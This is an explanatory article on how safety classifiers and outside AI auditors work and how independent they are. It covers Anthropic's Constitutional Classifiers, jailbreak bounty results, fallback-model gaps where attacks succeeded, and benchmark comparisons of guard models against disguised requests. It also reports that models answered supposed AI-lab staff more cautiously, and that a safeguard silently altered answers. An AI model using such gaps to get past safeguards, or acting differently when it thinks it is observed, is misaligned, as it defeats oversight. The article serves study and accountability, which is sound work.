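# Independence and accountability of third-party AI auditors and safety classifiers

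## What safety classifiers and outside auditors do

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, and governments concerned about AI, rely on two kinds of check. A safety classifier is a model that takes a fraction of a second to score the prompts, outputs or actions in a single exchange for a defined kind of harm, such as help with making a chemical weapon. An outside auditor or evaluator is an organisation that examines a whole AI system, or the company behind it, and reports what it found. This examination may take weeks.

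Suppose a user asks a chatbot why nobody should mix bleach with ammonia. Before the chatbot's model answers, a classifier scores the question for chemical-weapons content, say 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The developer (the company that trained the model) has set the blocking threshold at 0.5, so the question goes through. The model explains that the mixture gives off toxic fumes, and a classifier scores that answer too as the model writes it, without the user noticing. Now suppose the developer has publicly claimed that its classifier catches 95 per cent of requests for help with chemical weapons. An outside organisation spends six weeks trying to get past the classifier, reads the developer's test records, and reports that the figure holds for questions in English but falls to 70 per cent in other languages. The report doesn't block any requests, but it gives the public a way to judge the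 developer's claim, which the classifier alone can't do.

### Three roles

In the first arrangement, which engineers call inline filtering, the classifier scores live traffic and can stop a response immediately. Engineers measure its performance by its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags. Because almost all traffic is harmless, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most blocked requests are harmless. For example, if a service receives a million requests a day, 100 of which seek help with a weapon, a filter with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false-positive rate will stop 95 of the dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones. Fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests will be dangerous. The developer can lower the score at which the filter blocks a request to catch some of the remaining five,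 but the filter will then block more harmless requests, such as ordinary questions about bleach. The person who chooses this threshold and the definition of harm usually works for the developer.

Most outside testing of AI models is non-binding verification, meaning that the developer may lawfully disregard the result. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses to find out what it can do or whether it behaves badly; other evaluations look at the company's safety procedures. A developer that dislikes the result may choose to fix the problem, disclose it or postpone a release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make the results informative outside the settings in which the model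 was tested.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) sorts developers' uses of outside assessors into confirmation, robustness and supplementation. The Forum is an industry body of companies that build the most capable models. In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own tests, for instance by re-running one in which a model fell just below a danger threshold. In robustness work, they apply their own methods, which include attacking the safeguards as a malicious user would. In supplementation, they provide skills the developer lacks, such as biosecurity expertise, and the Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims. Who pays matters little for a supplementing expert, who is close to a consultant, but it matters a lot for an organisation that confirms a claim on which the public will rely.

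The Forum generally holds that outside assessment complements a company's internal safety work and cannot replace it. This is the view of the companies under examination, but there is a good reason for it. Internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply, and an outside review captures one point in time, though this does not mean that the internal work is enough.

An audit checks a company's systems, practices or claims against criteria stated in advance and reaches a conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for verifying developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against standards. It also proposes a four-step scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit justifies. While an evaluator might report that a model solved 12 of 40 hacking tasks, an auditor would report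 whether the company had followed its own rule for responding to such a result.

An audit may be voluntary, which makes it a form of non-binding verification, or a law may require it. A law that requires a company to undergo an audit may or may not also require it to publish the results or fix the problems the auditor finds.

The terms for this work are not settled. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) says it aims to clarify a field in which people use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) draws on accounting and uses "audit" only for an examination of outcomes, which is usually punitive and done after a system is in use. It uses "assurance" for work that also examines the process behind those outcomes and can run throughout development. Other writers define the terms differently, so a checker's actual work is a safer guide than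 its label.

### First, second and third parties

A developer that tests its own model carries out a first-party check. In its 2024 chapter on *independent evaluations*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) granted that internal evaluations were then more mature, and that pressure to open them to outsiders might make companies less frank with themselves. It still found self-assessment unlikely to suffice, because those who evaluate themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. Bogen adds that a company free to design its own tests may pick in advance the ones most likely to make it look good.

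A second-party check comes from an outsider with a contract or a financial tie to the company. By this strict definition, much of the work that the press calls "third-party" is second-party. Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California Assembly, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. Bogen notes that METR, a nonprofit that has designed and run tests with leading developers, has asked people not to regard that work as meaningful oversight.

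Strictly speaking, a third-party check comes from someone with no tie to the company being checked, such as a journalist, academic or advocacy group working without the company's help. In everyday use, the term is broader. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights nonprofit, applies it to any outside party that assesses, evaluates, audits or verifies AI systems.

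One developer can also test another's system, an arrangement that fits none of the three categories well. Unlike a company testing itself, the rival gains nothing from the model's launch, and its staff are not used to the model's faults. It also has skills and computing power that few nonprofits can match. But it sells a competing product, so it may benefit from an embarrassing result, or from a lenient one if the other company will test its models in return. The test is independent of the developer but not of the industry, because both companies have an interest in showing that the industry can look after itself.

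### What independence consists of

Financial auditors distinguish independence in fact from independence in appearance, a distinction that is also useful for AI. A checker is independent in fact if no interest or pressure biases its methods, findings or decision to publish. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would have no reason to suspect such bias. A checker may well have one kind of independence without the other, but outsiders must rely mostly on appearance because they cannot inspect an auditor's motives.

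Bogen describes two audits of hiring software that differed widely in their safeguards for independence. HireVue hired the auditing firm ORCAA to examine its assessments of video interviews. HireVue published the report but required readers to accept a legal agreement first, and the report did not disclose how much the company had influenced its wording. Academic researchers audited pymetrics with unusual care. They published the contract, protocol and budget. The company paid their university through a research grant before it received the results, and the contract barred it from editing the findings or limiting their circulation, except to protect proprietary information. Other scholars still criticised the researchers for apparent conflicts of interest. The safeguards probably did much to make the audit independent in fact, but the company being audited had still funded it.

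Ownership is the easiest part of independence to check. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work on a developer's premises, asks that the developers neither own nor govern the evaluating organisation. It would also rule out other significant business with the developers and any payment that depends on the findings. These rules don't remove the hardest financial pressure, which is the hope of being hired again. Bogen observes that an auditor with full control of its report may still soften it to get more work from the same company or another.

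Who selects an auditor is closely tied to who pays it. The Federation of American Scientists complains in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on assessors they select. The danger of letting companies select their assessors is well known from finance. In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl recalls that before the 2008 crash, banks paid the agencies that rated their packages of loans, and if one agency hesitated to give the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The banks' freedom to choose rewarded lenient agencies, even if none was corrupt. A similar problem arises on a smaller scale when a developer controls the evaluation method. By picking the questions, the model version and the number of days, it partly determines the result before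 the evaluator starts.

Staff ties are harder to see. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that the Forum's twelve member organisations depend on donors linked to the AI industry and exchange staff with that industry. The Forum, which the nonprofit laboratory Transluce founded and chairs, already had a standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance* page dates to December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He also argues that the standard is lenient about ties through family and friends, does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator, and cannot address an evaluator's worry about losing future access. His tone is hostile, and a tie does not prove that anyone's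 findings were biased. But his objections concern the appearance of independence, which a pending job offer damages even if it does not affect the report.

An evaluator has editorial control if it alone decides what its report says. Developers usually also want the right to redact information before release, which is reasonable for customers' data or a working method of attack. The Forum would accept redaction for a limited time and on listed grounds such as security and privacy. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards doubts that such limits hold. She told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that redactions will be a political and commercial question. If the developer settles disputes over redactions, the list of permitted grounds does little to protect the evaluator's editorial control.

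### Grades of access

A checker with only query access sends prompts to a system and reads its responses, as any customer could. This can show that a fault exists, but it is much weaker evidence that none does. The results can also mislead. Bogen gives the example of a system that passes statistical tests for bias while still relying on stereotypes to reach its conclusions. Testers may also fail to see a system's ordinary behaviour. Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce kept the tasks the same and varied who the user appeared to be. Models answered supposed employees of AI laboratories more cautiously, though the effects were small on average.

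Access to model internals lets a checker examine the weights (the numbers set during training) and the computations inside the model, or test a version with fewer safeguards. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues that evaluators of complex risks need controlled access of this kind and information on where the training data came from. Weights don't show whether managers overrode a warning, so a checker also needs access to documents, records and staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless to an auditor as none. "These auditors need access to people, primarily," he said.

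There is disagreement over how much access auditors should have. The Frontier Model Forum favours giving them the minimum information necessary, with protection for training data and weights. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for access equivalent to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, with exceptions for the data of customers and other third parties. The companies' security concern is reasonable, since each additional person with access to the weights is another route by which they might leak. But investigators often learn what information was necessary only after seeing it, and a developer that alone decides what is necessary also controls part of the investigation's method.

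People with more access to an AI system tend to be less independent of the company that developed it. In Bogen's comparison, a company's own staff see the most and are the least free to speak, while journalists and unaffiliated academics can say what they like but mostly see the system from outside, usually after its release. Evaluators with contracts fall in between. A law can ease this trade-off by giving access to someone the company did not choose.

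### Accountability, and six questions

Both the checker and the developer need to be accountable. The checker has to answer for a careless method, an undisclosed interest or a clean report on a dangerous system. Scholl doubts that penalties for this are heavy enough, and cites the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who faced a fine of just $745,000. The developer has to answer for what it does with a finding. Bogen cites research showing that companies often fail to act on bad results from their own internal evaluations. They can also ignore a sound outside report if no board, regulator or court can ask about it afterwards.

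Outside checks can do harm when accountability fails in both directions. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment may miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than people. The last could happen under proposals Scholl describes, which give developers partial protection from legal liability if they obtain certification. If the certifier is lenient, the developer is still protected, and a person injured by its product has a weaker legal claim than they would have had without a certifier.

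Whether a particular check deserves trust therefore depends on its details, and six questions bring most of them out:

1. What may the checker decide? A filter can stop a response, while most evaluators can only report.
2. When does it act? It may act during each exchange, before a release, at fixed intervals or after an accident.
3. What does it examine? The object may be one message, a model, a safeguard or the conduct of a company.
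4. Whom must it be independent of? The developer comes first, but rivals, donors and governments can have interests in the result too.
5. What may it see, and who can refuse it?
6. To whom does it answer, and what happens if it is wrong? For a filter, the question falls on the people who chose its threshold.

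## Filters inside the product: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude family of AI models, has described its filters in two research papers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets out the original design, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that replaces most of its parts. Both papers deal mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are designed to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts built to extract help that a model would normally refuse. The researchers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. Someone without scientific training could use it to get through a long process step by step, but would get stuck with a trick that works on only one question in ten.

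### From a written policy to a stopped answer

The filter starts as a document Anthropic calls a constitution, which lists in ordinary English what users may and may not get from the model. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, while the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues found the permitted list essential for limiting refusals of harmless questions.

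A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes questions and answers covering both lists. Software translates, rewords and disguises these examples, and another model adds simulated attacks. Anthropic mixes in harmless material from outside contractors and trains a Claude model on all of it to tell harmful from harmless. Because the examples come from the constitution, the company can change what the filter blocks by editing that text and retraining the filter.

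The 2025 design has two classifiers. One reads the prompt before the model answers. The other reads the answer as it appears, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, it estimates p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ), the probability that the finished answer will be harmful (y = 1) given the tokens so far (t₁ to tₖ). In training, Anthropic compares the estimate at every position with the label of the complete text, so the classifier learns to predict from a partial answer whether the whole will be harmful. If the threshold is 0.5 and the estimate stays near 0.03 for forty words and then jumps to 0.6, the service stops the answer there. It can't take back the first forty words or resume if the estimate would have fallen later, so in practice the outcome depends on the highest estimate so far.

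The user may then get a refusal or an answer from a different model. Anthropic sells its most capable model as Claude Fable, which anyone can use, and as Claude Mythos, which has looser filters and is open only to some customers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when the current Fable blocks a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, and Opus 5 answers blocked requests about biology. This fallback makes a false positive less harmful, since a biologist with an innocent question gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. But safety then depends partly on the weaker model. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points out that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

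### What the tests found

Anthropic first built a prototype that prioritized resistance to attack over everything else. Through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, it invited 405 people to attack the prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. No report contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards provides. One report initially seemed successful because a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the text. The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

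The paper's better-known figures belong to a later version, which the bounty hunters never attacked. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, jailbreaks in automated tests on chemical-weapons questions succeeded 86 per cent of the time against the model alone and 4.4 per cent with the filter. Refusals of live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and computing use rose by 23.7 per cent. The refusal figure also depends on how much the constitution forbids. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the wider constitution covering all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 per cent. Anthropic also mentions that a bounty programme found a universal jailbreak, which ended the early record of none.

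One of the 2025 classifiers checked only the prompt and the other only the answer, so neither could catch harm that was apparent only from the two together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier" that evaluates the answer alongside the prompt. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, so they put a screen that needs less compute in front of it.

In the final design, the screen is a probe, a small formula that takes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model already computes as it writes and converts that sum into a probability of harm. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the harm may begin only near the end, so ordinary training would penalise the probe for calling a harmless opening harmless. The researchers therefore weight each token in proportion to exp(z), where z is the probe's raw score averaged over 16 tokens. This gives little weight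 to harmless openings and a lot to confident false alarms in harmless exchanges. The averaging keeps one odd word from setting off the filter.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two raw scores as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about Google's models, traces this arrangement to a 2001 object-detection system in which a layer that needed little computation threw out most of the negatives. OpenAI also uses two tiers, but Cunningham and colleagues note that its first tier checks whether the subject is a sensitive one such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

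The 2026 paper compares four designs. A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
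| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design with probe | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and easy to believe, and Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1 per cent. The evidence for greater robustness is encouraging but thin. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk vulnerabilities, and the final design had one. The guarded models and some of the questions also differed between tests. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier, though only with a lot of effort and automated tools.

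Anthropic also advertises an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 per cent in 2025 to 0.05 per cent. The previous generation refused only 0.073 per cent when retested in 2026, and the drop from that figure is about a third. Two designs in the table that are easier to explain refused less than the final one. The 0.05 per cent is the share of all exchanges that were flagged, some of which were presumably harmful.

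### Why most blocks are mistakes

A lower false-positive rate doesn't solve the base-rate problem if harmful requests are also rarer. If a service handles 10 million exchanges a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, a filter with 95 per cent recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent catches 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and blocks about 10,000 harmless ones. Only 95 / (95 + 10,000), or 0.94 per cent, of its blocks are correct.

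The table puts numbers on the choice of threshold for this service. The rates are invented, but any classifier shows the same pattern.

| Blocking threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges missed per day | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 1% | 1 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Middle | 95% | 0.1% | 5 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
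| High | 80% | 0.01% | 20 | about 1,000 | 7.4% |

Going from the middle threshold to the low one catches four more harmful exchanges and blocks another 90,000 harmless ones, or 22,500 for each extra catch. Many people would accept that ratio if each catch might prevent a mass poisoning, but it would be unreasonable for a filter against petty fraud. Measuring the classifier can't settle which threshold is right, because that depends on how bad the harm is and how much a wrongly blocked user loses.

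Sharma and colleagues published their rule for choosing the two classifiers' thresholds. They tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three caps on false positives. One cap allowed false positives to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A regulator might well do the reverse, setting a minimum recall and making the company accept the resulting refusals.

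Recall per exchange is also a weaker measure of protection against a determined attacker than it seems, because the attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues give an illustrative model in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. Over ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, and they probably aren't, since a method that works once is likely to work again. Repeated attempts can be traced, however, if someone keeps records of them.

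### Independence for a filter that its developer builds

Anthropic writes the constitution, trains the classifier, chooses the threshold and reports the results, so a filter like this can't have the independence expected of an auditor. It can still have weaker forms of independence that are useful.

One is technical separation. A different model that only judges the exchange may catch a prompt that gets the guarded model to help. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a sample of prompts from their bounty. Attacks succeeded about 16 per cent of the time against a model with no safety training and 14 per cent against one with it. Adding the classifier on prompts cut the figure to 2 per cent, and adding the one on answers cut it to 0.5 per cent. On those prompts, the separate classifiers reduced successful attacks far more than the model's own safety training did.

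The classifiers were never fully separate from the model they guarded. In the 2025 bounty, they were retrained copies of it. The 2026 probe seems the least independent part of the system because it reads the guarded model's internal computations. Yet Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with an outside classifier's scores than two outside classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Pairing the probe with an outside classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. A second filter is useful when its errors differ from the first's, and this also matters when the filter comes from another company.

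Whoever sets the threshold faces more pressure to loosen it than to tighten it. In the worked example, 10,000 people a day have a reason to complain about a wrong block, and some of them are paying customers, while the five harmful exchanges that slip through generate no complaints. Anthropic has faced this kind of pressure. When it decided in June 2026 to keep customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks, it acknowledged in a report that the policy would pose "real risks to our business success", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. A company could let staff whose pay and promotion don't depend on sales set the threshold, and require written reasons for any loosening. The published rule of 2025 leaves open who may change its caps.

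The HackerOne participants who tested the classifiers were outsiders, but Anthropic paid them, chose the questions and supplied the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the best-scoring participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than in the filter. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and the nonprofit FAR.AI have also attacked versions of the classifiers. Help Net Security reports that three outside organisations examined the model underneath Fable 5.2 before its release, which is different from examining the filter around it. The claim that the new filter is as robust as the old one comes from Anthropic itself.

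### Records, notice and appeal

A wrongly blocked user needs a record of the exchange, and so does an auditor who wants to know how often that happens. Records are a privacy risk, and many companies pay for assurance that a supplier keeps none. But Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) that some attackers steal a business customer's login, and that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

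Anthropic's compromise, which it began to roll out in November 2026, keeps the 30 days of prompts and responses in cloud storage that the customer controls. According to Business Standard, the customer holds the encryption keys, and the cloud provider runs Anthropic software that periodically scans the stored data. If the software finds signs of a sophisticated attack, the customer gets an alert with the details and decides what to do. Anthropic gets an alert too but can't read the data. OpenAI offers eligible customers zero retention on its most advanced models and is testing a system that would hide prompts from OpenAI even while its computers process them. These designs protect customers well, but an auditor who wanted to check a sample of Anthropic's blocks would have to request the records from each customer that controls its own storage.

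Whether users should be told when a filter changes an answer became a public dispute in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Fable 5. One of its safeguards, aimed at requests that could help someone build advanced AI, changed the model's answers without notifying the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, and objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, 0.03 per cent would be 3,000 exchanges. Users can't appeal against a bad answer if they don't know that a filter caused it.

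Anthropic reversed the policy. In a statement that *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces, it said that hidden safeguards had allowed narrower targeting with very few false positives, but that this was "the wrong tradeoff". It warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust will mean more false positives for a while. This is a real drawback of telling users about safeguards, and an outsider can't easily check it. Users can contest a block by sending feedback from Anthropic's coding tool, clicking thumbs-down in the chat service, or filing an appeal form if they reach the model through their own software. Anthropic says these reports help it tune the classifiers, but an appeal in the usual sense also gives the person who complains a decision, preferably from someone who didn't set the threshold.

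A visible block can still disrupt work. The anonymous tester seconds0, who tested Fable 5 with 120 harmless questions, reports that a block in the coding tool appeared as an error message about Anthropic's usage policy. When several AI agents work together, one such error can halt the whole job.

### Changes and exemptions

Anthropic changed Fable's filters at least four times between June and November 2026. After the June reversal, it added a new classifier in July, when Fable 5 returned from a suspension under US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that led to those controls "in over 99% of cases". The figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier blocks others. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*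 (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent because too many were mistakes, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Fable 5.2 followed in November with about 55 per cent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1.

Many of these changes were probably improvements. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the June release, Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad. But blocks can fall either because the classifier got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones or because the company moved the threshold and accepted more misses. Outsiders can tell which only if the developer publishes both recall and the false-positive rate, measured on the same test set before and after the change.

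The exemptions are broad too. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes. This is a sensible answer to the base-rate problem, because people who find software flaws for a living would otherwise account for many of the false positives. It also moves the decision from the classifier to whoever approves applications, and a mistaken approval lets through all of a customer's traffic rather than one exchange. Help Net Security adds that business customers can use Mythos 5.2 inside Anthropic's code-scanning product without joining the cybersecurity programme. Their use is limited by what the product can do rather than by the programme's vetting. For either route, an outside reviewer would want to know how many customers have an exemption, what evidence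 supported each one, and how often Anthropic has withdrawn one.

### What the system cards disclose

Developers report on their safeguards in system cards, long documents published alongside a model. Anthropic states clearly in its cards that exemptions exist. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two configurations, with extra safeguards on the version for general use. The cards also record some changes. In the revised card for Fable 5, Anthropic lists the edits it made when the hidden safeguard became a visible fallback, so readers can see that the policy changed and where.

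Error rates are harder to establish. Anthropic's headline figures for its 2026 releases are mostly relative, such as 55 or 85 per cent fewer blocks, so readers can't work out how many people are affected without knowing the starting number. The research paper's figure of 0.05 per cent doesn't supply that number, because it describes a weapons filter on an earlier model, while Fable's filters also block penetration testing and most biology research. Benchmarks give a rough idea of the filters' effect. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz reports that the classifiers' trigger rate on a test called FrontierBench fell from 42 per cent to 5 per cent with that model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so the gap between their scores measures how much the filters reduce performance. paddo found in Anthropic's own results table that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench,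 a test of command-line work, because cybersecurity filters triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

The cards also leave unclear what would make Anthropic tighten a filter. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his commentary on the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the company's judgement that the model falls short of its next biological-risk threshold, but complains that readers need to know what result would have crossed it.

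The passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote from OpenAI's 2025 documents explains that a fast check for biology content runs before a more intensive one. A biologist whose request is blocked cannot learn from this description how often the check is wrong, where to appeal or who gets an exemption. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card with cards from OpenAI and Google. It examines how transparent and verifiable the documents are, and Simula's researchers did not set out to test the models. Someone reading system cards this way can notice that an error rate is missing, but needs access to the filter to confirm a published one.

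## Filters supplied by another company: open-weight guard models

Anyone can test an open-weight guard model, whereas outsiders need Anthropic's help to measure the error rates of its filters. A guard model is a safety classifier that its maker releases separately for others to deploy, and "open-weight" means anyone can download the trained model and run it. A business can build a chatbot on one company's model and screen the traffic with another company's guard. In that case, the supplier trains the guard, the deployer runs it in a product, and the developer trains the model that answers.

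### A fixed list or the deployer's own rules

Meta released the first Llama Guard in 2023. Llama Guard models label text as safe or unsafe against a general list of harms, which had grown to 14 categories by the time of *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025). A fixed list is convenient for a deployer whose concerns match the supplier's, but it is little use to a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

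A conventional classifier has to be retrained to apply a new policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier isn't given the policy itself, but infers it from thousands of examples that people have labelled under that policy.

Each time it runs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the content to judge, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A forum's staff can write a rule against cheating, try it on some old posts, and reword it the same afternoon. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, and safety reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of all computing in some of its launches.

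A guard may also take a policy as input without applying it. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for user-defined policies, notes that Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, keeps to its own list of harms even when it is given the user's policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guards for this fault by keeping the image the same and changing the policy so that the correct verdict flips. A deployer could run a similar test on text by writing two policies that require opposite verdicts on the same twenty posts and counting how many verdicts change.

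Other guards include *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a downloadable constitutional classifier for several languages, and the Polyglot guards in *Exstill* (2026). IBM's Granite Guardian has reached version 4.1.

### How the guards compare

Researchers who publish a comparison of guards often include one of their own, but Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, does not. Hu took about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, from each of seven public English test sets and ran four guards on six of the sets. Llama Guard 3 caught 65.5 per cent of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Google's ShieldGemma caught 49.8 per cent and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent. Its policy covers only four types of harm, which accounts for some of its misses. General-purpose models doing the same job wrongly flagged an average of 32.9 per cent of the harmless items.

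Neither guard is better for everyone. Hu's formula for the cost of a guard's errors is

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate,

where π is the share of traffic that is harmful and λ is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If 1 per cent of traffic is harmful and both errors count equally, ShieldGemma costs 0.043 and Llama Guard 3 costs 0.051. If a miss is ten times worse, the order reverses, with ShieldGemma at 0.088 and Llama Guard 3 at 0.082. The supplier knows neither π nor λ for a particular product, so the deployer has to make this choice.

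Results also vary a lot with the test. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extracted rules from 17 regulatory sources and generated 20,000 test items in 13 language settings, writing each in its own language instead of translating from English. Some requests broke a rule openly, while others hid the same intent in professional or bureaucratic wording. The harmless items were also difficult, because they mentioned the same dangerous subjects for a permitted purpose.

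| Guard | Recall, open requests | False-positive rate, open requests | Recall, disguised requests | False-positive rate, disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 30% | 4% | 16% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 44% | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |

The comparison is uneven because gpt-oss-safeguard received the relevant rule with every item, while the other three worked from their own lists. Some of the rules concern how companies develop and deploy AI, which a general list of harms doesn't cover. The table does show how much a fixed list can miss when local law defines harm differently. Small gaps between scores mean little, since human annotators agreed with the labels only 81.6 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues also trained their own guard on data from the same project, and it had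 the highest overall scores on their test. Llama Guard 3 caught 3 per cent of the disguised requests but 65.5 per cent of Hu's harmful items, so a recall figure is almost meaningless without the test set it came from.

A guard model's results in English are a poor guide to its performance in other languages. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test built around African languages, every family of models scored highest in English, where gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 score of 97.26. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The study calls English-centred results "a deceptive ceiling" for languages with less training data. One plausible reason, given in *HaloGuard 1.0*, is that a guard may be able to reason in a language but still judge badly in it, because its training never covered the line between safe and unsafe content in that language.

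False alarm rates also differ widely. On one set of harmless items in *Exstill*, the larger Polyglot guard flagged 9.8 per cent, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two sizes of Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 per cent. The Polyglot guard's own makers ran that test. Their accuracy scores are also generous to Qwen3Guard, which can answer "Safe", "Unsafe" or "Controversial". They count "Controversial" as either safe or unsafe, depending on which gives the better result on each test set. A deployer has to choose one reading in advance, so it can expect somewhat lower scores.

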